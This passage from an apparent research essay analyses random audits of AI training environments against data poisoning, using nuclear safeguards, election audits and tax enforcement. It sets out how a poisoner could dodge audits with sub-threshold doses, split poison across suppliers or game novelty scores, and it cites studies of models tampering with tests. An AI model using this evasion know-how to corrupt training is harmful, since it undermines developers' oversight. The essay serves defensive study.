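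Raising the minimum takes much more inspection time. At the instruments' stated speeds, an experienced inspector needs about four hours to take the measurements in the plan above. Krieger and colleagues calculate that reaching a 50% detection probability would take 17 hours, and that reaching 90% would take 53 hours and 379 scans, which they call unrealistic.

A crude check of everything is a poor substitute for careful scans. In another example, the pond holds 2,000 assemblies, each with half the plutonium needed for a bomb. The inspectors scan 20 and look at the other 1,980 with the simple viewing device. The worst-case detection probability is about 3%, because the viewing device can't detect a diverter who leaves one pin in each assembly. The digital camera, which has middling sensitivity, helps much more. To reach a worst-case detection probability of 90% in this pond, the inspectors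 need 1,072 scans if they also use the viewing device, but only 560 if they use the camera instead.

A developer may be tempted to use the same kind of crude check, since an automated reviewer like DeepSeek's can cheaply look at every environment. Such a screen rules out the most blatant poisoning, but how well it works against a careful poisoner depends on the smallest dose of poison it can reliably detect.

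### Mixing deep and quick audits

The fuel pond example applies easily to training environments. The developer again has 2,000 environments of 100 tasks each, and the poisoner needs 400 corrupted tasks in total. A deep audit detects any number of corrupted tasks in an environment. A quick audit costs half as much but detects the poisoning only if at least 30 of the environment's tasks are corrupted. The developer's budget covers 60 deep audits, 120 quick ones, or a mixture, and each selected environment gets one audit, either deep or quick.

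The poisoner's two serious options are to corrupt 29 tasks in each of 14 environments, where only deep audits count, or to corrupt all 100 tasks in each of four environments, where every audit counts.

| Deep audits (illustration) | Quick audits | Detection probability, 14 environments with 29 tasks each | Detection probability, 4 environments with 100 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 34.8% | 11.5% |
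| 40 | 40 | 24.7% | 15.1% |
| 27 | 66 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 20 | 80 | 13.2% | 18.6% |
| 0 | 120 | 0% | 21.9% |

The poisoner picks the lower figure in each row. With 20 deep and 80 quick audits, the auditor's worst case is about 13%, as in the fuel pond. Moving money from quick audits to deep ones raises the worst case to about 17%, at 27 deep and 66 quick. If more money moves, the poisoner switches to full doses and the worst case falls. Under the best plan, the poisoner does equally well by keeping doses under the threshold or by concentrating full doses in a few environments.

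The rule of thumb gives this balance without trial and error. The detection probability depends roughly on the number of poisoned environments times the number of audits that could detect the poison. The two options are equally risky when 14 times the number of deep audits equals four times the total number of audits, or two and a half quick audits for every deep one. The same algebra shows that, at low audit rates, some quick audits are worth including if they cost even slightly less than deep ones. This holds for any quick-audit threshold that a fully poisoned environment would exceed.

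Making the quick audit more sensitive has a limited effect. If it could catch doses of ten or more tasks using the same resources, the best mixture would be about 10 deep and 100 quick audits, with a worst-case chance of about 20% of catching the poisoner. A sample of this size is likely to miss four fully poisoned environments among 2,000, and only more audits would change that.

If the developer will accept a probability β of missing all r poisoned environments among N, it needs about N × (1 − β^(1/r)) audits that can recognise the dose those environments carry. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that this formula, the IAEA's approximation, gives at most three samples more than the exact one in all cases relevant to safeguards. In the illustration, a worst-case detection chance of 50% requires 97 deep and 222 quick audits, about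 three and a half times the original budget. Raising that chance to 90% requires 304 deep and 572 quick audits, nearly ten times the budget.

These worst-case figures are the ones to use in the deterrence condition from the inspection game. A detection probability of 17% deters only a poisoner who would lose nearly five times as much from exposure as they would gain from success. A developer that assumed 14 poisoned environments and perfect audits would have calculated a detection probability of nearly 50% for its 93 audits, and concluded that they deter anyone with slightly more to lose than to gain.

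### Unequal doses

The analysis so far assumes that every poisoned environment gets the same dose. The IAEA makes the same assumption about diverted nuclear material, mainly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and calls it the equal diversion hypothesis. A real diverter, like a real poisoner, can vary the amount from one target to the next.

Krieger and colleagues tried one mixture, in a pond of 2,000 assemblies where the sampling plan guaranteed a 50% detection probability against equal diversion. Their diverter took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of another 10, again 384 in all. The detection probability rose to 91%. They asked whether equal diversion might always be the worst case, and left the question open. One example can't settle it, and this mixture was a weak plan for the diverter because it exposed 31 assemblies to the scanner instead of 14, and the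 30-pin removals were just large enough for the camera to detect.

The 2019 paper also reported a lower figure of 85% when the inspectors used the camera before the scanner. Joyce and colleagues, including the earlier paper's lead author, traced the difference to a mistake in the formula and proved that the order has no effect. A developer can likewise do its deep and quick audits in either order.

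When audits are rare and the damage is proportional to the number of corrupted tasks, equal doses are close to the worst case. Let m be the lowest value of q(x)/x at any dose x. An environment with dose x adds at least m × x to the poisoner's risk, so the total is at least m × M, however the poisoner divides up the attack. Equal doses at the x where q(x)/x = m reach that minimum, provided M divides evenly by x.

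When the corrupted tasks don't fill a whole number of environments, the poisoner can do slightly better by corrupting some environments fully and one partly. Suppose the poisoner needs 410 corrupted tasks and the developer does 40 deep and 40 quick audits. Four environments are too few, so the best equal plan corrupts 82 tasks in each of five, for a detection probability of 18.5%. Corrupting four environments completely and ten tasks in a fifth lowers this to 16.8%, because the quick audits can't detect the corruption in the fifth. So the answer to the open question is no, at least in this illustration, but the difference is small enough for a developer to cover with a few extra audits.

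Differences in the size of environments are a bigger problem. The IAEA's sampling plans treat all items in a group as holding the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) studies what happens when the amounts differ and the diverter empties as few items as possible. Training environments vary far more than fuel assemblies, from a single task to hundreds. If one environment had 400 tasks, the poisoner could put the whole attack there, and the 93 audits of the best mixture would find it less than 5% of the time. The developer therefore needs to audit large environments at a higher rate than small ones, or divide them into blocks of similar size and sample the blocks.

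### Whether the damage adds up

The calculation also assumes that 400 corrupted tasks do the same damage wherever the poisoner puts them. The evidence for this is mixed and comes from small models and other kinds of training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the experiments behind the figure of 250 documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch and planted a trigger phrase that makes a model produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, and the number needed hardly changed with the size of the model, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This supports treating M as a fixed number that the poisoner has to reach.

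When Souly and colleagues packed the poison more densely into the batches of data that a model processes together, the attack needed more of it. They suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for the attack to work. They saw the effect only at high densities, which they don't expect in realistic attacks. It might still matter for a poisoner who concentrates the poison in a few environments, if the developer trains on many tasks from one environment at once. If a dose x does damage e(x), the poisoner minimises q(x)/e(x) instead of q(x)/x. For example, if fully poisoned environments lost a fifth of their effect, the poisoner would need five of them instead of four. The probability of detecting a poisoner who does this would rise from 17.4% to 21.2% under the best mixture, and the developer could shift some money from quick audits to deep ones.

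Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Countdown-Code* that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, in contrast to Souly and colleagues, but their experiments varied both together. They studied models that can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks the answer. They first trained small models on a fixed total of 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning. In one model, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% after 100 cheating examples, and at roughly half after either 200 or 400. The damage was far from additive, rising sharply between 100 and 200 examples and then flattening.

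In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) did separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. They gave models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion, and 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The same number of examples also had a much weaker effect in some kinds of data than in others. Perhaps a rare trigger needs only a fixed number of examples because nothing in the clean data contradicts it, whereas a general attitude has to compete with everything else the model learns. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested on training environments.

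The chance of detecting an attack depends heavily on how many tasks the poisoner must corrupt. As an illustration, if the poisoner needs 400 corrupted tasks, the best mixture of audits detects the attack about 17% of the time. If the poisoner needs 2.5% of all 200,000 tasks, or 5,000, the same audits detect it about 91% of the time. Developers who want to know whether random audits are worth the money could learn more from measuring M, the number of corrupted tasks needed, for the attacks they fear than from refining the sampling plan.

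The order of training matters too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with loopholes in the scoring. When they used a simulator to choose a better order for the same tasks, training ran 96.6% longer before half of a model's attempts were cheats. The experiment tested accidental cheating, but the result suggests that a poisoner can't know exactly how much poison will be enough, because the developer decides the order later. The threshold was steep in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, so a careful poisoner would add a margin. Corrupting 800 tasks to be safe would raise the probability of detection from 17% to about 32%.

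### How much an auditor can know about recognition

The developer needs the curve q(x) before it can find the poisoner's best dose. Safeguards researchers have measured such curves for some of their instruments. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* describes fitting both step-shaped and S-shaped curves to gamma-ray spectrometer readings taken as plates were removed from a fuel element. Joyce and colleagues consider the S-shape more realistic than a sharp threshold. On an S-shaped curve, q(x)/x is low at small doses, highest somewhere in the middle and lower again at the largest dose, so the poisoner still chooses between hiding and concentrating. But hiding no longer stops working at an exact dose, which makes planning harder for both the poisoner and the developer.

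Nobody appears to have published a curve of this kind for audits of training environments, and measuring one would require planting known doses of poison for auditors to find. q may not even rise with the dose. *Prevented is Not Protected (2026)* tested detectors on a different problem, poisoned documents that a language model looks up while answering a question. When one document was poisoned, the two best detectors ranked a poisoned set above a clean one 99.9% of the time. With five poisoned documents, they did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. These detectors measured contrasts between documents, and five poisoned documents that agree with one another presumably no longer stand out.

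The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution (2026)* has the opposite weakness. It looks for the same suspicious answer in several documents, and it performed worse when fewer documents were poisoned, although the attack was also weaker then. If audits of environments behave similarly, a check for tasks that stand out will miss an environment that is corrupt throughout, and a check for repeated patterns will miss a single bad task. Using both checks would leave the poisoner fewer safe choices of how much to poison than using either one more often.

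An auditor can also make it riskier to spread poison thinly by pooling what the audits find. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) consider adding a test on the combined differences between declared and measured amounts across the whole sample to the usual test of each item. The combined test is better at detecting many small thefts, because honest measurement errors partly cancel out while thefts all point the same way. A developer could do something similar by recording every scoring error its auditors find, even those too minor to justify an accusation, and checking whether an unusual number of them reward the same behaviour. This would work best against a poisoner who had spread the poison over hundreds of environments. With only 14 poisoned environments and 93 audits, the sample would usually contain at most one of them, so there would be nothing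 to pool.

Draganov and colleagues found that some poison survives checks on the training data even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker made it. For such poison, q may be close to zero at every dose.

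## Dividing the audits among suppliers and kinds of environment

The plans described so far sample all 2,000 environments at the same rate, but the environments in a real collection differ in who made them, how large they are and how much they are used in training. The developer's own engineers may have written half of them, for example, and a company that opened last year may have supplied others. A developer can sort its environments into groups by these differences and sample each group at its own rate. Statisticians call the groups strata and the method stratified sampling.

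Nuclear inspectors routinely divide their inspections among groups of items. Bevill and colleagues explain that the IAEA puts items in the same group, or stratum, if they contain similar amounts of nuclear material and behave similarly when measured, so it separates large items from small ones. Each stratum gets its own sampling plan, designed to catch a state that takes a whole bomb's worth of material from that stratum.

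Stratifying also fixes how many audits each group gets. If one supplier made 200 of the 2,000 environments, a random list of 100 will include ten of them on average, but five or fewer about one time in twenty. This is a minor benefit, because the detection formula already accounts for unlucky lists. The main reason to stratify is to audit some groups at higher rates than others, and the developer has to decide how much higher.

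### Poison split between groups

A plan that looks adequate for each group separately can be weaker against someone who uses several groups at once. Bevill and colleagues work through an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant with 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched uranium and 600 of natural uranium. A diverter who takes everything from one group is safest with natural uranium, where the worst-case detection probability is 13.2%. The diverter's best combination takes about 80% of the material from the enriched stock, 20% from the depleted stock and none from the natural uranium, which lowers the probability to 11.2%.

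This is because the diverter needs 75 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 and an enriched cylinder holds 60 kg, so stealing only enriched uranium means tampering with at least two cylinders. It is safer to take 59.8 kg from one enriched cylinder and the rest from the depleted stock, where the inspectors would notice such a small loss only 2.6% of the time.

Something similar can happen with training environments if the developer needs more than one suspicious finding before it acts. As an illustration, suppose two suppliers have delivered 1,000 environments each, the developer audits 5% of them, and it investigates a supplier only after finding two suspicious environments from that supplier. This is a reasonable precaution when honest bugs are common. Forty poisoned environments from one supplier would trigger an investigation about 60% of the time, but twenty from each supplier would trigger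 at least one investigation only 46% of the time. Counting findings across both suppliers would bring the chance back to 60% but cause more false alarms.

To find the worst combination, the developer has to search through the ways of dividing the poison. Bevill and colleagues first calculate, for each stratum, the lowest detection probability at each of 100 possible amounts. Trying every combination for the uranium plant then took 810,000 evaluations and 15 seconds on their computer, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of strata.

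Their faster method, dynamic programming, combines the strata two at a time. It lists every pair of amounts from depleted and enriched uranium, adds up the material and multiplies the two chances of escaping detection. It then discards any pair that offers no more material and no better chance of escape than another pair. The remaining pairs act as a single stratum, which the method combines with natural uranium in the same way. Discarding pairs early is safe because the chances of escape multiply, so a worse way of using the first two strata stays worse whatever the diverter does in the third. The method gave the same answer in under 0.3 seconds. For 20 suppliers with 100 possible amounts each, it would need at most about 190,000 evaluations if the developer keeps 100 amounts after each step, whereas trying every combination would be impossible.

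Both methods tend to overestimate the detection probability, because a diverter can choose an amount between the 100 on the list. In a plutonium example with four strata, each stratum had a detection probability of at least 90.8% by itself. The calculated probability for combined diversion fell as the list of amounts became finer, reaching 84.6% before the calculation became too slow to refine further. *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability* instead estimates the probability by simulation and calculates the error in the estimate.

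### If the poisoner attacks one environment

The developer can use these calculations to find the weakness in a plan, but also needs a way to choose a good one. Let v_i be the harm environment i could do if poisoned, and p_i the probability of auditing it. A poisoner who attacks only that environment can expect to do (1 − p_i) × v_i of harm.

The developer wants the largest of these expected harms to be as small as possible. If one environment offers more than the others, the poisoner will choose it, so the developer should move audits there from somewhere else. No further move helps once every audited environment offers the same expected harm, k. Environments with v_i below k need no audits, because even certain success there is worth less to the poisoner than a gamble elsewhere. So:

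p_i = 1 − k/v_i if v_i is greater than k, and 0 otherwise

This is equalised coverage, a standard result in security game theory. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) presents fast methods for finding optimal random allocations when there are very many targets.

Suppose that the developer's 2,000 environments fall into three groups. Its own engineers wrote 1,000, each of which could do 1 unit of harm. Established suppliers made 800, which could do 2 units each because training uses them more. A new supplier made the other 200, which could do 5 units each. Under equalised coverage, a developer with 100 audits would use them all on the new supplier's environments, examining half of them. The poisoner could then expect to do at most 2.5 units of harm, compared with 4.75 if the developer sampled everything at 5%.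 The developer would begin auditing the established suppliers' environments only if it had more than 120 audits.

The same logic extends to several targets when the harms add up. Korzhyk and colleagues model an attacker who strikes a fixed number of targets at once, and they add the payoffs across targets. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, consider smugglers who hide goods of different values in places of limited capacity, such as shipping containers. In equilibrium, the places fall into zones with equal detection probabilities within each zone, and the inspector may leave some places uninspected. The best strategies in their model do not depend on how good the inspector's detectors are, so hiding that information gains the inspector nothing. This result may not hold for poisoning, because the smugglers can't make their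 goods harder to recognise, whereas a poisoner who knows what an audit can detect will adjust the dose.

Smuggling also differs from poisoning because finding drugs in one container doesn't stop the other containers, while finding one poisoned environment can lead the developer to the rest. So if the poisoner needs many environments, the developer cares most about the chance of finding at least one of them.

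### If the poisoner needs many environments

Suppose the poisoner needs 50 units of harm in total. They can use ten environments from the new supplier, 25 from established suppliers, 50 in-house ones, or a mixture. The developer wants all of these options to be equally risky for the poisoner, who will otherwise choose the safest one.

Write q(v) for the chance that an environment with v units of harm escapes audit. If one environment with 4 units is to be exactly as risky as two with 2 units each, then q(4) must equal q(2) × q(2). More generally, q(a + b) must equal q(a) × q(b) for any amounts a and b. An exponential function has this property, which gives the rule

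p_i = 1 − exp(−v_i/w)

where w is a constant that the developer adjusts until the probabilities add up to the number of audits it can afford. If the developer decides on each environment independently, the chance of missing a whole set of poisoned environments is exp(−V/w), where V is their total harm. The poisoner gains nothing by splitting that total differently.

In the illustration, w is about 34.7. The developer audits 2.8% of the in-house environments, 5.6% of those from established suppliers and 13.4% of those from the new supplier. The table compares this division with four other ways of using 100 audits.

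| Plan (illustration) | Audits: in-house, established, new | Detects 50 poisoned in-house | Detects 25 poisoned established | Detects 10 poisoned new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 50, 40, 10 | 92% | 72% | 40% |
| Same number for each group | 34, 33, 33 | 82% | 65% | 84% |
| Everything on the new supplier | 0, 0, 100 | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| In proportion to harm | 28, 44, 28 | 76% | 76% | 78% |
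| Exponential rule | 28, 45, 27 | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The poisoner picks the lowest figure in each row. Sampling everything at the same rate detects the attack 40% of the time, because the poisoner uses the new supplier's environments. If every audit goes to the new supplier, the poisoner uses other environments and is never detected. Equalising coverage led to this same plan for an attack on one environment, so a developer that misjudges how many environments the poisoner needs can end up with no protection.

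The exponential rule detects the attack 76% of the time with the same 100 audits. Uniform sampling would need about 268 audits to do as well. By the earlier deterrence condition, the exponential rule deters a poisoner whose gain from success is up to 3.2 times their loss from exposure, compared with up to 0.67 times for uniform sampling.

If the developer decides on each environment independently, the number of audits varies, and in the illustration it would usually fall between 80 and 120. The developer can instead audit exactly 28, 45 and 27 environments from the three groups, chosen at random within each group, which gives almost exactly the same worst case.

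### Where the exponential rule comes from

The rule was designed to check election results. In the United States, officials often count votes electronically and then recount the paper ballots in a sample of precincts, which can differ greatly in size. Rivest (2007), in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, considers an adversary who knows each precinct's probability of being recounted but not which precincts will be. The adversary must corrupt precincts that together have enough votes to change the result, and will flip at most 20% of the votes in any one precinct, since more would look suspicious.

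Rivest tested the exponential rule on 640 precincts from a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, ranging from 132 to 1,637 votes. He assumed a winning margin of 1% and a recount of 19 precincts. Uniform sampling had an 18% chance of finding fraud large enough to have changed the result, and the exponential rule had a 38% chance. The exponential rule favors larger precincts, which take longer to recount, but when Rivest gave uniform sampling enough extra precincts to equal the expected workload, its chance rose only to 20%.

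Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2008) developed the method in a conference paper with the same title. They also recommended a similar method, in which the auditor draws precincts one at a time, and each precinct's chance of being picked each time is proportional to how much fraud it could contain. The auditor may draw a precinct more than once but recounts it only once.

Financial auditors have long used a similar method called dollar-unit sampling. They pick dollars at random from a company's books and examine the accounts that contain them, so each draw is ten times as likely to select a $10,000 account as a $1,000 one. A developer could likewise pick at random from the 3,600 units of harm in its collection. In the illustration, 100 draws would select about 97 different environments and have a 75% chance of finding the poison. Any of these methods is fine when the rates are low, because 1 − exp(−v/w)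 is then close to v/w and the exponential rule is almost the same as sampling in proportion to harm.

The rule can fall short of optimal if single environments are large compared with what the poisoner needs. Rivest gives an example with three precincts of sizes 3, 4 and 5, an adversary who needs a total of 8, and an auditor who can recount two precincts on average. The exponential rule detects the fraud 89% of the time. But the adversary can't reach 8 without the largest precinct, so an auditor who always recounts that one is certain to detect the fraud. Rivest found that the rule was often essentially optimal when the adversary needed at least two or three times the size of the largest precinct. In the illustration, the poisoner needs ten times what the largest environment can carry.

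If an environment could carry more than the whole attack, the developer should count only the amount the poisoner needs, because the excess is no use to the poisoner. In the illustration, the developer would count such an environment as 50 units and audit it 76% of the time. A developer with a few such environments might do better to audit them all and divide the remaining audits among the other environments.

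The developer can also calculate the poisoner's best reply exactly for any set of independent audit probabilities. Rivest does this with dynamic programming, adding one precinct at a time and recording the best chance of escape for each total number of votes. A developer that adjusts its audit rates for practical reasons should repeat the calculation with the new rates.

### Concentrating or spreading the effort

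The exponential rule spreads audits over all three groups, but spreading them is not always best. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2003) studies an inspector who divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties. The best division depends on the detection function, which gives the probability of catching a violation for each amount of effort spent on a party.

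If the function is concave, each extra hour adds less than the one before, and the inspector should divide the effort between the parties in fixed shares. If it is convex, each extra hour adds more than the one before, and the inspector should choose one party at random and spend all the effort there. For example, suppose that ten days of work on a supplier give an 80% chance of finding its poison. Choosing one of two suppliers at random then gives a 40% chance, whichever supplier the poison is in. Dividing the ten days equally is better if five days on a supplier give a 60% chance, but worse if they give only 20%.

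Under random sampling, each extra audit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, because it partly duplicates what earlier audits would have found. This makes the detection function concave, which is why spreading the audits works well in the illustration. But the function can start out convex, with each audit adding more than the last, if auditors have to learn a supplier's software before they can recognise anything wrong with it.

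Suppose two suppliers each provide 1,000 environments, one supplier's set includes ten poisoned environments, and the developer has the resources for 100 audits. The table shows how the best plan depends on the effort needed to learn a supplier's software.

| Cost of learning one supplier's software (illustration) | Detection if the developer audits both | Detection if it picks one at random |
|---|---|---|
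| 10 audits' worth of work | 34% | 31% |
| 16 audits' worth of work | 29% | 29% |
| 40 audits' worth of work | 10% | 23% |

Picking one supplier at random to audit works only if the poisoner can't find out which one in time to react. A developer that audited its suppliers in a fixed rotation would lose this protection. Learning the software takes less effort after the first round, so a developer might concentrate its audits at first and spread them out later.

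### Whether the poison can move

Another argument for concentrating audits depends on announcing where they will happen. In *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, Lando and Shavell (2002) imagine taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false claim and would pay a $1,000 penalty if caught. If the tax authority can audit 6% of them, the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. If it instead announces that it will audit only the half whose names begin with A to M, it can audit 12% of them, which raises their expected penalty to $120, and they stop cheating. The other half would have cheated in either case, so the authority loses nothing by not auditing them.

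Lando and Shavell note that concentrating enforcement on one group fails when offenders can avoid the places where enforcement is heavy. Drivers can switch to a road without patrols, but taxpayers are unlikely to change their names to avoid an audit. Lando and Shavell also show that the advantage disappears if the authority can buy more enforcement at a constant price, because any enforcement worth buying for one group is then worth buying for the other.

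Poisoners may resemble either the taxpayers or the drivers. An employee with a grudge can usually alter only their own employer's environments. If every potential poisoner were limited in this way, auditing some suppliers heavily could deter their employees without making employees elsewhere more likely to attack. But an intelligence service can look for a recruit at whichever supplier is audited least. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were the most likely attackers, so a developer should probably assume that poisoners can switch to suppliers that are audited less.

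A developer that expects separate violators in different places might follow the example of chemical plant inspections. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) describes how the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention selects ordinary chemical plants that could make ingredients for weapons. The organisation inspected 521 of more than 4,560 such plants between April 2000 and December 2007. From 2002 it picked a country at random, with an equal chance for each, and then a plant in that country. In 2008 it changed the rule to take more account of how many plants a country has.

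Sengupta and Hassan looked for the rule that maximised the expected number of countries caught violating the treaty. Among rules based on a power of the number of plants, the best made a country's chance of selection roughly proportional to the square root of that number. A country with 100 plants would be about ten times as likely to be picked as a country with one. Large countries get less than a proportional share because catching the same country twice adds nothing to the total.

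This rule would be a poor model for a developer facing one poisoner who can choose among suppliers. Sengupta and Hassan assume that an inspection is equally likely to find a violation at any site, and they don't let a violator choose the site after learning the rule. In the three-supplier illustration, giving each supplier the same number of audits lowers the worst-case detection probability from 76% to 65%.

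### Limits on who can audit what

The treaty also limits inspections in each country to 20 a year or three plus 5% of its plants, whichever is lower. Suppliers might negotiate similar limits in their contracts. If the established suppliers in the illustration allowed only 20 audits in total, the poisoner could poison 25 of their environments and face a 47% chance of detection, however many audits the developer did elsewhere. Avenhaus and Kilgour similarly conclude that fixing in advance how inspectors must divide their effort can be very inefficient.

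A shortage of specialists has the same effect. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) extend their model of hospital audits to auditors who can each examine only some of the targets, for example because they specialise in finance or privacy. For any group of auditors, the audit probabilities of the targets that only they can examine can't add up to more than the number of audits they can do. If the people who understood the established suppliers' environments could do only 30 audits of them instead of 45, the worst-case detection probability would drop to about 62%. Training a few more people to audit those environments would then help more than hiring general auditors.

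Poison is also harder to recognise in some kinds of environment. If an audit recognises it with probability q_i, the developer has to divide the exponential rule's rate by q_i to keep the risk the same. Suppose audits of the new supplier's environments miss the poison half the time. If the developer keeps its original rates, the poisoner will choose that supplier and face a 50% chance of detection. Recalculating the rates with the same 100 audits raises that chance to about 68%, with nearly half of the audits going to the new supplier.

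### Estimating the harm an environment can do

A developer has to estimate v_i, the harm each environment could do, whereas an election auditor knows how many votes each precinct reported. A simple starting point is the number of tasks a poisoner could corrupt without an automatic check detecting them, multiplied by how often training uses each task. If a check like the quick audits in the earlier example, which detect 30 corrupted tasks, covered every environment, an environment with 100 tasks would count as 29.

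This leaves out how strongly the model learns from each task, which is harder to measure. It probably varies between kinds of environment, as it did between kinds of data in Draganov and colleagues' experiments. A developer could plant harmless behaviours in different kinds of environment, train small models in them, and compare how well the models learn the behaviours. The results might not carry over to a larger model, but they would help show whether the number of tasks is a reasonable guide.

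The estimates affect the audit probabilities only through their relative sizes. If the developer doubles every v_i, w doubles too and the audit probabilities stay the same. But the predicted chance of detection depends on the absolute sizes, because these determine how many environments the poisoner needs.

Underestimating a group's potential for harm is worse than overestimating it. The table shows the results in the illustration if the developer assumes that each of the new supplier's environments carries 5 units of potential harm and the true figure is half or double that.

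| True harm per environment from the new supplier (illustration) | Detection at the rates based on 5 units | Detection at the correct rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 units | 76% | 81% |
| 5 units | 76% | 76% |
| 10 units | 51% | 68% |

If the estimate is too high, the developer wastes some audits on the new supplier, and the poisoner goes elsewhere and faces the same risk as before. If it is too low, the poisoner needs only five of the new supplier's environments and faces a much smaller risk. When the developer is unsure about a group, it should therefore favour the higher estimate. It can't do this for every group, because raising all the estimates together leaves the audit rates unchanged.

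The exponential rule also assumes that harms are additive, but they were not in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. If poison from several suppliers reinforces one behaviour less well than the same amount from one supplier, a poisoner who splits it will need more, and the true chance of detection will be higher than the rule predicts. If using different kinds of environment makes the behaviour generalise better, the poisoner may need less, which would make the true chance lower than predicted.

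## Using risk and novelty scores that the poisoner can influence

The groups in the last illustration depend on who made each environment, which a poisoner can't change quickly. An employee of an established supplier can't pass off the supplier's environments as the developer's own, and a new company needs time to become established. But a developer may also want to know which individual environments look suspicious, and could use a novelty score to find them. A program would compare each environment's tasks and code with those the developer already has, and give the least familiar environments the highest scores. The poisoner writes the tasks and code, and can guess that copying old environments will lower the score.

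Tax authorities have the same difficulty, because they choose whom to audit partly from figures that taxpayers supply. In *Tax Compliance*, Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein compare tax enforcement to a principal-agent problem, in which one party sets rules for another whose behavior it can only partly observe. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has models that learn how the lines of a tax return usually relate to one another and flag returns that don't fit. TIGTA, the inspectorate that oversees the IRS, reviewed these models in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). A taxpayer who knows what an ordinary return looks like can file one, so economists model filing a return as a move in a game.

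### Auditing everybody below a line

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared random audits with a cutoff rule. Under the cutoff rule, the tax authority announces an income level and audits everyone who reports less and no one who reports more. People whose true income is below the cutoff are certain to be audited, so they gain nothing by lying. People above it would be audited if they reported less than the cutoff. Reinganum and Wilde found that cutoff rules do at least as well as random audits, and are the cheapest way to get truthful reports when taxes and fines are lump sums.

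Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science (1986) pointed out that the authority ends up auditing only people with no incentive to lie, so the audits bring in no extra money. The authority still has to carry them out, because otherwise people with high incomes would start reporting low ones.

A developer that audits only environments above a novelty cutoff checks the ones a careful poisoner would avoid sending. The tax authority does the opposite when it audits low reported incomes, since those are what a cheat would like to report. The developer's rule is like auditing only people who declare unusually large incomes.

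A tax cheat also gives up more than a poisoner to stay on the safe side of the cutoff. Somebody who earns $200,000 and reports a cutoff income of $50,000 still pays tax on $50,000. A poisoner who keeps an environment's score just below the cutoff only has to put effort into disguising it, unless the disguise also weakens the poison. If it does, the cutoff limits the dose of poison, much as the quick audits in the earlier example limited it to 29 corrupted tasks.

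### Choosing audits after seeing the reports

The cutoff rule works only if the tax authority keeps its promise about which returns it will audit. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) drops this assumption because an authority that has already received the returns would often do better to break its promise, and taxpayers know it. In the paper's model, taxpayers have either high or low incomes. Some always tell the truth, and the others lie if they expect to gain from it. The authority sees each report and then decides whether an audit is worth the cost.

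Let t be the tax that a false report avoids, F the fine and c the cost of an audit. The authority breaks even on auditing low reports when a share c/(t + F) of them are false. A taxpayer who is indifferent to risk breaks even on a false report when the chance of an audit is t/(t + F). For example, if a false report saves $1,000, the fine is $4,000 and an audit costs $500, then 10% of low reports are false and the authority audits 20% of them.

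This resembles the game between Munich's ticket inspectors and passengers, except that here the cheats hide among honest taxpayers who make the same report. Once enough taxpayers are willing to cheat, having more of them doesn't change the total number of false reports, because each one cheats less often.

The outcome is much worse if the authority can't afford enough audits. If deterrence requires auditing 20% of low reports and the budget covers only 10%, every high earner who is willing to cheat does so. Each additional cheat also lowers the others' chance of being audited, because the same number of audits has to cover more low reports. Graetz and colleagues attribute this widespread cheating largely to the assumption of only two incomes. In a related model where people choose how much to hide, a tight budget increases cheating more gradually. A poisoner may be closer to the two-income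 case, since an attack below the necessary dose achieves almost nothing.

The authority in this model wants revenue, and a developer that judged its audits by the number of faults found would behave similarly. After seeing the scores, it would audit unfamiliar environments, where honest bugs are probably more common, and neglect ordinary-looking ones, where a poisoner might have hidden something. The developer therefore needs to commit, before it sees the scores, to auditing ordinary-looking environments, and it shouldn't pay its auditors for each fault they find.

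### Separate rules for separate classes

A tax authority also knows things about taxpayers that they can't easily change, such as their occupations. It can use this information to sort them into audit classes, each with its own rule. Suzanne Scotchmer's *Audit Classes and Tax Enforcement Policy* (1987) analyses this arrangement. The same report can mean different things in different classes, since a declared income of $40,000 is unremarkable for a waiter but surprising for a surgeon.

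This idea also works well for training environments, with the strata described earlier as the classes. A novelty score can then be used to choose among environments within a class. An environment that closely resembles the old ones is unremarkable from the company that wrote them, but odd from a new company that the developer hired to write something different.

### How much weight a score can bear

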